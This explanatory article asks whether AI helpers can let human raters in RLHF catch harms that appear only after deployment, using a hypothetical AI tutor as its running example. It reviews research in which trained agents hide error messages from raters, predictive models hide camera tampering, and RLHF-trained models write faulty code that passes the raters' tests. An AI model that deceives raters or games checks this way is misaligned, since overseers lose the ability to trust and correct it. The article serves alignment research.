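# AI-assisted evaluation and harms that appear only after deployment

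## How people train AI systems with AI help, and where delay enters

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the AI more likely to give answers like it. Raters can reward only the qualities they notice, and they notice less as AI systems take on longer and more technical work. Researchers have therefore proposed giving raters AI helpers that check facts, summarize long texts or point out errors. These helpers address flaws already present in the output when it is rated. Other harms appear months or years after release, once many people rely on a system or conditions have changed. It is an open question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, whether AI help during rating can reduce these later harms.

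### Ratings, reward models and RLHF

Training on people's ratings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behavior to get more reward. An explanation of photosynthesis has no built-in score like a video game's, so developers create one from people's choices.

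*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model trained to continue text from the web, and they train it on sample questions and answers until it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Next they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward the kind of answer that scores well. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

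The arithmetic of the reward model is simple. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, developers commonly describe people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of ranking. Each answer gets a number r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

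If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point higher, it has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model then replaces the raters and can score answers that no person has read. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, to keep training from over-optimizing the score.

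Ordinary reinforcement learning can account for delayed consequences because the program maximizes a sum of rewards over many steps, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A chess program can learn to avoid a move that wins a pawn now but loses the game thirty moves later, because the loss falls within the same game. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer usually make up the whole episode, so the sum has only one term, the reward model's score for that answer. Developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but it still ends long before the school year or career in which its effects play out. What happens to the user afterwards affects training only if the rater foresaw it and let it influence the choice. Such ratings are foresight feedback, meaning that the rater gives them before anyone knows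 the outcome.

RLHF is now one of several methods that developers use after a model's initial training. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks answers automatically, for instance by testing whether the answer to a math problem is correct. The check runs as soon as the model answers, so it also leaves out later consequences.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the best-known plan for extending ratings to work that people cannot judge alone. Their 2018 paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divides the training of an AI agent, a system that acts in an environment to reach a goal, into two problems. A reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The user does not have to demonstrate the task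 or know which action led to which result.

This division of labor helps only if people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behavior, which Leike and colleagues assume is true of many tasks. Reviewing an academic paper, for example, takes far less effort than doing the research. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to devise.

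Sometimes even the evaluation is too hard for a person without help. The material may be technical, like machine code, or complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. It may be a vast quantity of numbers, like the internal activity of a neural network. Leike and colleagues also list "delayed effects", such as those of introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem, so they meant their remedy to cover delay from the start.

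The remedy is recursive reward modeling, which trains agents in sequence. The user trains agent 1 with unaided ratings. Agent 1 then helps the user evaluate agent 2's work during training, and at each later step k, agent k−1 helps the user evaluate agent k. The helper might supply background information, summarize a large body of data, interpret agent k's internal workings, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off. The user still gives the rating but does a smaller share of the evaluation work as the sequence continues.

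Leike and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it properly, the user would have to read each novel in full, which would make every rating slow and expensive. Instead, an assistant can summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user rates the book using these reports. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do these tasks, so the user can train the assistant by reward modeling too.

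Recursive reward modeling requires each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge, and the user must divide the evaluation into parts without leaving any aspect out. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by an early helper would lead to larger ones later in the sequence, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names the accumulation of errors as a central difficulty of the method. There is still little evidence of how well it works. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes it among the ways to supervise agents that work too fast for human review or outside the reviewer's expertise, but finds it too early to rank these methods for agents in commercial use. Written critiques from AI models, a more modest form of help, have a better record. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that they have helped people find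 flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems.

The assistant can read the whole fantasy novel, which contains everything the user wants to know about its plot or prose. But the ecosystem has not yet responded to the gene, so the assistant can only collect what biologists know about similar cases and predict the result. The user then rates that prediction along with the gene.

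### What counts as delayed harm

As an everyday running example, suppose a company trains a tutoring assistant for schools. Raters compare pairs of replies to pupils' questions, and they tend to prefer clear, friendly and complete solutions over replies that ask the pupil to attempt the next step. The reward model learns this preference, and the tutor learns to satisfy it. Pupils like the tutor, and their homework improves. But by the end of the school year they have learned less than they would have without it, because the tutor did much of the thinking for them.

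The tutor is hypothetical, but researchers have described the pattern. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the long-term effects of AI use and argues that training on immediate preferences favors responses that satisfy people now at the expense of their later welfare. According to the review, relying on AI can give learners a false sense of competence while their real understanding weakens. It also cites evidence that carefully designed tutors improve learning, so the harm is not inevitable, but a rater's liking for a reply does not distinguish a good tutor from a bad one. Neth observes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that people care about education but measure test scores. Test scores are an imperfect measure of education, and a rater's approval of a single reply is a much less direct one.

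Delayed harm is a bad effect of an AI output or system that appears only after release, often months or years later. By contrast, a rater with enough knowledge, time and help can find an insult, a false statement or a dangerous instruction by reading the output. *Reality Check* (2025) draws a similar distinction between first-order effects, such as whether a system's immediate output is accurate or toxic, and second-order effects, which are the long-term consequences of using AI in the real world. Delayed harm covers only the bad second-order effects.

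A harm that appears late is not always hard to detect early. Suppose an AI tutor teaches a wrong rule for multiplying negative numbers in September, and pupils lose marks for it in June. A careful reader could have caught the mistake in September. This is a dormant fault, a defect already present in an output that does damage only when later conditions trigger it. The harm from a tutor that helps too much is harder to detect, because every reply may be correct and kind on its own. The harm comes from several hundred such replies together with the way pupils respond to them. A reviewer can't find it by examining a single reply, although an experienced teacher might well suspect that the habit would cause harm.

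Short tests of the whole system can mislead too. *SPHERE* (2025), a framework for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, separates evaluation over minutes or hours from evaluation over days, months or years. Short evaluations are cheaper and show how people behave in a limited setting, but the novelty of a tool can distort the results. A class that tries the tutor for one afternoon may respond well partly because the tutor is new.

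### Why the delay matters

A single disappointing tutor would be a problem for one company and its customers. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes what could follow if the same thing happened across a whole society. Christiano, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF, worries about the difference between goals that people can easily measure over short periods and goals that they cannot. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but this trial and error will not reveal whether a vote for Alice helps create the society Bob wants. Christiano also contrasts reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty with increasing that person's knowledge, which closely fits the case of the tutor.

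Institutions already favor what they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that raise the measured score. For a while, people would notice the resulting problems and fix the measures. In his scenario, the systems eventually become too complex for such fixes, and human intentions lose their influence over where society goes. Carl Shulman objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. Christiano thought it most likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But Shulman's outcome depends on someone recognizing the damage in time, which is difficult when harms develop slowly.

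Experiments have reproduced the basic mechanism on a small scale. Leike and colleagues reprint a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward model gave the agent higher and higher scores while its actual game score plummeted. The researchers could detect the divergence because the game had its own score. Schools also measure results, but the marks arrive in June, after the company has trained and sold the tutor.

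An obvious response is to wait for the real outcome and train on that. The position paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that this leaves less room for cheating. A system that learns from approval can succeed by producing whatever the rater rewards, whereas one that learns from outcomes can exploit only the narrower gap between an outcome and its measurement. But waiting has drawbacks. Denton and colleagues point out that long-term studies of people are hard to run on a large scale, that many other influences act on the same people, and that the findings generally arrive after developers have built the model. A later measurement can also be the wrong one. Platforms that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to counting how long users stayed with the service, but in many cases this longer-term measure still failed to capture whether users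 were better off. Similarly, a pupil who opens the tutor every evening until June may be learning or may be dependent on it.

Developers therefore have reason to ask how much they can learn before release, and whether an assisted evaluator, a person who rates outputs with an AI helper, can reduce delayed harm as well as visible mistakes. Theory addresses what such a person could know before the outcome occurs. Experiments with AI critics measure how well people find existing flaws, and some software faults have gone unnoticed for years in code that anyone could inspect. Some researchers have shown raters simulated consequences before they judge outputs. This works only as well as the simulation predicts, so the forecasting record of AI systems matters too. The most direct evidence comes from problems that companies discovered after release and from trials that followed users over time.

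## What an evaluator can know during training

A rater comparing two tutoring replies in September can read them, draw on what people already know about teaching, and ask an AI helper to search the replies and that knowledge more thoroughly. This may be enough to anticipate a harm in June if the evidence for it is in the replies themselves or follows from them together with existing knowledge. It may not be enough if the harm also depends on how people and institutions respond, or on events that nobody can predict.

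### Where the evidence lies

Suppose the tutor tells a nine-year-old that to multiply a number by ten, you add a zero. This is a dormant fault visible in the reply itself, because the rule works for whole numbers but turns 2.5 into 2.50. A helper can try the rule on 2.5, and the rater can confirm in a few seconds that it fails. The helper is useful here because it tries cases that a busy rater would skip.

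Suppose the tutor teaches pupils to solve everything with a calculator, and the June exam forbids calculators. The replies contain no errors, but anyone who knows the exam rules can predict what will happen. A helper can look up the rules and explain the consequence. It may miss or misread a rule, but the rater can check its work because every step relies on a document that already exists in September.

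The tutor that does too much of the thinking is a harder case, because the harm depends on what pupils do with its solutions. Some will copy them, while others will study them and then try a similar problem alone. If homework improves, teachers may also move through the syllabus faster, which would leave the pupils who relied on the tutor further behind. A helper can collect studies of similar tools, but someone still has to judge whether these pupils and teachers will behave like the ones in the studies. The rater can question the resulting forecast but has no way to confirm it before deployment.

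Some harms cannot even be forecast. A flood might close the school for two months and leave the tutor as the pupils' only teacher, a job nobody designed it to do. A helper could include floods in a long list of possible disruptions, but it would have no reason to single them out. The list might still lead a rater to favor a tutor that teachers can adjust or switch off during the year, which would reduce the harm from disruptions that nobody predicted.

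A harm can move from one of these groups to another as knowledge grows. For the first company to sell an AI tutor, the effect of too much help depends on reactions nobody has measured. Once researchers have followed several classes for a year, the next company can infer a good deal from their findings. Assisted evaluators can therefore anticipate more as studies accumulate, provided the new system and its users resemble those studied.

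### The logical analogy

Leike and colleagues had a formal reason for thinking that helpers could extend human judgment a long way. Leike and colleagues compare reward modeling to a type of problem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. An agent proposes a behavior x, and the user decides whether it is acceptable. If φ(x) stands for "x is acceptable", training the agent resembles solving

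∃x φ(x)

which reads "there is an x such that φ(x) is true". A classic example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding the trip can take exponential time in the worst case with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly by following it.

With a helper, the formula becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y) is true". One agent proposes the behavior x, another responds with an assisting answer y, and the user evaluates the two together. It is easiest to think of y as an objection and of φ(x, y) as "x withstands objection y". The user cannot go through every possible objection. But if the helper finds the strongest one and x withstands it, x should withstand the weaker ones too. More helpers add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". Mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they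 care about with a finite number of these alternations, which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that their method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

All of this depends on the user being able to evaluate φ for the given x and y. In the example of the rule about adding a zero, x is the rule, y is the number 2.5, and evaluating φ takes one multiplication. But suppose y is the objection that pupils who get such replies will know less in June. Whether x withstands this objection depends on the state of the pupils in June, which nobody can know in September. The formula therefore needs another variable, s, for that state, and becomes φ(x, y, s).

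The user could insist that x be acceptable in every possible future, but no tutor would pass, since some imaginable future makes any reply harmful. The user has to weigh the futures by how likely they are:

Σₛ p(s | x) · φ(x, y, s)

Here p(s | x) is the probability of future s if the tutor gives reply x, and φ is 1 if the reply withstands the objection in that future and 0 if it does not. The sum is the probability that the reply turns out well. One helper may put it at 0.9 and another at 0.6. They can argue about it, and the user can check some of their claims, such as whether a study exists and how old its pupils were, but no chain of objections can settle the number in September. Some researchers therefore simulate s, so that the rater has an outcome to look at.

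The helper's training also depends on the user's ratings, so the missing variable affects it too. A user who cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one will tend to reward whichever is more convincing.

### Dividing the evaluation without gaps

The user also has to divide the evaluation among the helpers without leaving a gap. Leike and colleagues warn that the new agent might otherwise optimize the neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the company asks separate helpers to assess a tutor's accuracy, clarity, tone and safety, but none to assess how much of the work the pupil does. The tutor can then score higher on clarity by writing out every step, with no penalty for doing the pupil's work, and the harm may grow even though all four helpers report correctly.

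Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the breakdown while another looks for aspects it omits. This might well work for the tutor, since teachers have long discussed how much help is too much, and a critic that has read their work could name the missing aspect. Someone must still assess that aspect, and a critic is less likely to name one that becomes important only after schools have reorganized around the tutor.

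As an alternative, Leike and colleagues suggest judging the breakdown by its results in the world, though they mention the idea in only one sentence and do not test it. If the tutor scored well on all four aspects but the June marks fell, the breakdown was incomplete, and the company could reward an agent for proposing a better one. This would catch omissions that nobody had imagined, but each attempt would take a school year, and the marks alone would not identify the missing aspect.

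Even after a complete breakdown, the user still has to combine the answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that recursive reward modeling may fail at this step when the pieces of evidence share the same errors. They discuss AI agents that assess the safety of more advanced AI, but the same arithmetic applies to the tutor. If five helpers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a problem and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance may be close to 1 in 10, and the user can't tell from five favorable reports which case applies.

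In most fields, people eventually correct such errors because later experiments or real events expose them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this only works when people can safely learn from failures. A school can wait for outcomes and then replace a bad tutor, although that year's pupils will have been taught badly. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case where an overly optimistic assessment leads to the release of a misaligned AI, which could do catastrophic damage before anyone finds the error.

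### Whether judging is easier than doing

The assumption that judging is easier than doing is more plausible for delayed harm than it may seem, because raters in RLHF only have to compare replies. A rater comparing a tutor's replies has to choose the one likelier to help the pupil, not predict the pupil's exam result. Much of what makes that result unpredictable, such as the pupil's health or the difficulty of the exam, has nothing to do with which reply the pupil received. The rater can also ask why the tutor withheld an answer and judge the explanation.

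Raters do not need to be right very often. If they pick the reply with the better long-term effect only 55 percent of the time and their mistakes are random, the reward model will still learn the right order over thousands of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, 55 percent corresponds to a score difference of 0.2, which is small but favors the better reply.

When something visible misleads most raters in the same way, collecting more ratings makes the reward model's wrong ranking more certain. For example, raters who like complete solutions may pick the better reply only 45 percent of the time, which makes the score difference −0.2. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect such errors. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. An explanation from the tutor helps only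 partly. If the tutor explains that pupils remember a method better after trying it themselves, the rater can check whether research supports this, but must still guess whether the pupil will try the problem or close the app.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how widely the effort of checking an answer varies. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The claim "This tutor will improve children's mathematics" is also much quicker to make than to check.

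Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Tasks are most verifiable when everyone agrees on the answers and a checker can test each one within seconds and many at once. The check should also track quality closely and let people rank solutions by how good they are. How much a student learns in a year can't be checked quickly, and it is a noisy measure of the tutor because so many other things influence it. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, which are easy to check, so the law is a generalization and could have exceptions. If the law holds, training will improve a tutor fastest in the qualities that raters can check immediately.

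Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases makes code nearly as easy to check. For the tutor, the preparation might be a long study that finds an early sign of later learning, such as a short quiz taken without the tutor. Raters could then use the quiz as a surrogate measure if it met certain statistical conditions.

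AI has also complicated one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the reviewing of research papers. The software researcher Martin Monperrus observes that AI can now generate a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes reviewers hours. This does not refute Leike and colleagues, who compared judging a paper with producing a good one, since many of the new papers are bad. But it does make checking the bottleneck, and Monperrus concludes that automated papers need automated verification. Automation may well speed up the checking of proofs and citations, but a claim about what happens over a school year would still take that long to check.

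### Raters who see part of the situation

Even when evidence already exists, raters often see only part of it. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the rater sees a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation.

The rater in this model sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the course of events with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as though the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to make events look as good as possible to the rater.

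Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can send error messages where the rater will not see them. When the log contains nothing about one of the packages, the rater does not know whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that omits the package looks better than one that shows an error, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Training selects the behavior because the rater overestimates its results, so the agent does not need to intend to mislead.

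An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater finds tedious. If the rater tends to take silence as a sign that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

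Their main theorem states that these are the only ways to go wrong in this setting. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J_obs its value as it appears to the rater. The difference between them is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF settles on a behavior that looks better to the rater than the best behavior but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so J_obs − J is larger than it is for the best behavior. Since this difference equals the rater's overestimation minus the rater's underestimation, the rater must overestimate the behavior more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less while real value falls, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation.

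In a hypothetical example, a tutor that guides pupils might have a true value of 7 and be rated 7, while one that writes out full solutions has a true value of 4 and is rated 9. RLHF will favor writing out solutions, and the rater's overestimation will rise from 0 to 5.

The examples from Lang and colleagues concern facts that already exist when the rater looks. The same mathematics covers delayed effects if later events count as part of the situation and the rater never observes them. But a helper makes a much bigger difference in the software example, because with access to the machine it can recover the error message and show it to the rater. A helper in September can't show the rater exam results from the following June, because they don't exist yet.

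Accurate prediction could in principle make up for a rater's inability to observe delayed outcomes. Lang and colleagues consider a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves and how the world works, and who reasons perfectly. This rater would give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the expected result. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it implies that delay causes harm in their model only to the extent that raters predict badly.

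A developer who knows what raters cannot see may still be unable to correct for it, even with unlimited ratings and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. Suppose a week of good homework leads a rater to believe that a pupil has an 80 percent chance of learning well by June and a 20 percent chance of falling behind. A rater who values these outcomes at 10 and 0 gives the week an expected value of 8. A rater who values both outcomes equally, at 8, gives it the same expected value. If this is the only evidence, the developer cannot tell the two raters apart, although they want very different tutors. Other evidence could distinguish them if it led both raters to odds other than 80/20. In small experiments with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues found that accounting for what the raters could not see produced the best behavior in three of four cases where standard RLHF did not. In the fourth,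 the ratings left too much undetermined.

### Judging predicted outcomes

If an AI system can predict what will happen, people could judge the prediction instead of the reply. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea using an imagined building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the predicted footage without having to understand the actions, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best.

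The footage can look fine even after a thief has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. The prediction model must have taken the tampering into account to get the footage right, so it contains information that the people lack. An AI that predicts June marks poses the same problem. It could predict that the marks will look excellent because pupils did their coursework with the tutor, but show the rater only the marks.

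Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for situations simple enough to understand, but two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One translates what the prediction model has inferred into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two reporters disagree only in situations too complicated for people to follow, which is where people need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues found a plausible case, for every training method they considered, in which it could produce the second reporter instead of the first. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

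A way to get true answers from a model about what it knows would help with delayed harm when the model has worked out more than the rater has. If the model represents that most pupils will stop attempting problems by November, the rater could ask about it and get a true answer. If the model has no information about the question, an honest answer can only express uncertainty.

Even with honest answers, people may be unable to judge the distant future, because that may require ideas they do not yet have. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person should judge only the next 24 hours, using ordinary questions such as whether they are safe and have eaten. The person would also choose which future version of themselves to trust with the next judgment, and each version would choose the one after it. The AI predicts the whole sequence and takes the action that the last version would favor. This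 assumes that the AI can keep people safe and preserve their options while they work out what they want.

This plan may miss slow harms. A pupil who looks back on each day with the tutor sees finished homework and nothing to worry about. Christiano and colleagues recognize that small errors could add up and lead the sequence astray, though they note that people face the same risk in ordinary life. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips, without ever noticing anything wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing many versions of the person who saw different advertisements. Almost all of them would think making paperclips was a bad idea, so the one who disagreed would be suspect.

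Comparison can also mislead. In another case from Christiano and colleagues, people breathe a slightly altered atmosphere and gradually lose their judgment, too slowly for an observer to notice. Most possible atmospheres would have this effect, so when outcomes are compared, the sane one looks like the exception. Out of caution, Christiano and colleagues would therefore keep people, where possible, in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to. By the same reasoning, a school might change its teaching gradually, even if every trial lesson with the tutor went well.

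Their more practical suggestion for the human answers used in training is to train a critic that points out how a person's judgment might be mistaken. The critic may often leave the person too unsure to judge, which is acceptable as long as enough clear cases remain. But a critic could question the long-term effect of almost any tutoring reply. If raters abstained each time, the reward model would have no ratings on long-term effects, so raters need to know how often the doubts are justified.

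### How much a warning is worth

An illustrative calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose 5 percent of a tutor's replies would cause a delayed harm. A critic flags 60 percent of these, and it also flags 20 percent of the harmless replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

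Only 30 of the 220 flags, about 14 percent, are correct. The critic is three times as likely to flag a harmful reply as a harmless one, but most flags are on harmless replies because those are so much more common. If the harm were rarer, the share of correct flags would be even lower.

Now suppose a critic of computer code has the same record, and it gives an input with each flag that should make the program fail. The rater runs each flagged program on its input, which quickly rules out the 190 false alarms and confirms the 30 real faults. The rater then marks down only those 30 programs. The critic has missed 20 faults, but its false alarms have only taken up some of the rater's time.

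The tutor's rater has no such test. Marking down every flagged reply would penalize 190 harmless replies to catch 30 harmful ones, and it would train the tutor to avoid whatever the critic tends to flag. Ignoring the flags would discard useful information, since a flagged reply has a 14 percent chance of being harmful and an unflagged one less than 3 percent. Because a flag adds about 11 percentage points of risk, the rater should choose an unflagged reply over an otherwise better flagged one when the delayed harm would be more than about nine times as large as the visible advantage. This also requires an estimate of how serious the harm would be.

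The rates of 60 and 20 percent are assumptions, and a real developer would have to measure them. The code critic's developer can do this by running the tests, and can use the results to train the critic to raise fewer false alarms. The tutor's developer must wait until June to find out which warnings were right.

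## Experiments with AI critiques of summaries and code

People can confirm a flaw in a summary or a program right away, so researchers have been able to measure how much AI critics help raters and to train better critics. The main evidence that critics help comes from two experiments at OpenAI. Later studies of other kinds of AI help found that it can make raters less accurate, mostly on items the AI gets wrong.

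### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied summaries that answer a question about a text, such as what the setting of a story is. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is part of a video game. The researchers trained one language model on human-written examples to both write and criticize summaries. Paid raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. These raters could copy a critique into their own list with a click and edit it.

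Raters with this help found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticized 78 percent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 percent for raters working alone. They also gave those summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Raters shown eight critiques may accept some that are wrong, so these figures do not prove that the ratings improved. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Raters with critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, and raters without them 27 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. The people who wrote the summaries also judged the raters' other criticisms. They considered 71 percent valid for assisted raters and 73 percent for unaided raters, so the extra criticisms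 were about as sound as the rest. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with critiques.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but raters also found more serious errors. The task took people about ten minutes at most, so AI help could make only a small difference. Saunders and colleagues expect help to be most valuable on harder tasks, but they caution that a good result on an easy task may not carry over to harder ones.

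The model also failed to describe some flaws that it could detect. It could estimate the probability that a summary contained any flaw, so the researchers had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. One was to take the summary with the lower probability of a flaw, and the other was to take the one whose critiques named less serious flaws, as judged by people. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, which suggests that the model was using information that its critiques left out, and the difference was no smaller with larger models. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, however, the critiques worked better than the probabilities. With summaries, the model may have learned to associate certain writing styles with weak work, which would improve its estimates without giving it a specific flaw to name. A critic of tutoring replies could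 likewise give a reply a low score without being able to tell the rater why.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They built CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, to review programs that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a program should open only files inside a certain folder, so it checks that the file's path starts with the folder's name. CriticGPT points out that a user could bypass the check by creating another folder whose name begins the same way. A reviewer can confirm a security hole like this immediately, even if it might do no damage for years.

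Training a critic with RLHF requires people to choose the best of several critiques, which is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the program. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may miss a serious bug that the critiques also missed. Style also influences people's choices, and many programs have no serious bug to find.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as though they had caught it in a code review, then checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce the last requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

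Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from AI models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, based on the overall ratings.

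CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of fifty minutes on each review. Raters preferred the AI's critiques to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time. Planted bugs differ from the mistakes that AI systems make on their own, so the researchers also tested programs with natural errors. Raters preferred the AI's critiques in 63 percent of those cases. Earlier raters had noticed all of these errors, so the test leaves out the errors that people miss, for which a critic would be most useful.

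CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

R + λn

where R is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets the bonus for commenting on more of them. A larger λ produces more complete critiques with more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training an AI assistant, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection for each one.

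Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals to check whether comments were false.

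Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs. GPT-4 rather than human raters scored this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Without a known bug to refer to, raters agreed less about which critique was better, so the reward model had less consistent data to learn from. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this is why the critics trained without planted bugs did worse.

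The researchers did not train a programming assistant with the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and therefore a better assistant. But they noted that critics might introduce biases into the ratings, and that consistent biases could make RLHF less effective.

### Training against the rater's blind spots

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits the consistent errors of raters who have no AI help. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters judged work the models produced before and after the training, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

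After RLHF, raters approved more of the models' work, although it was barely more correct. With a reward model built for the task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent.

In the programming task, the researchers had noticed that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed every test the raters wrote, including tests not used in training. The programs were also harder to read, which made raters depend more on their tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

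The size of the effect is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The percentages from 2024 are therefore not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues do not question that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which Lang and colleagues derived mathematically.

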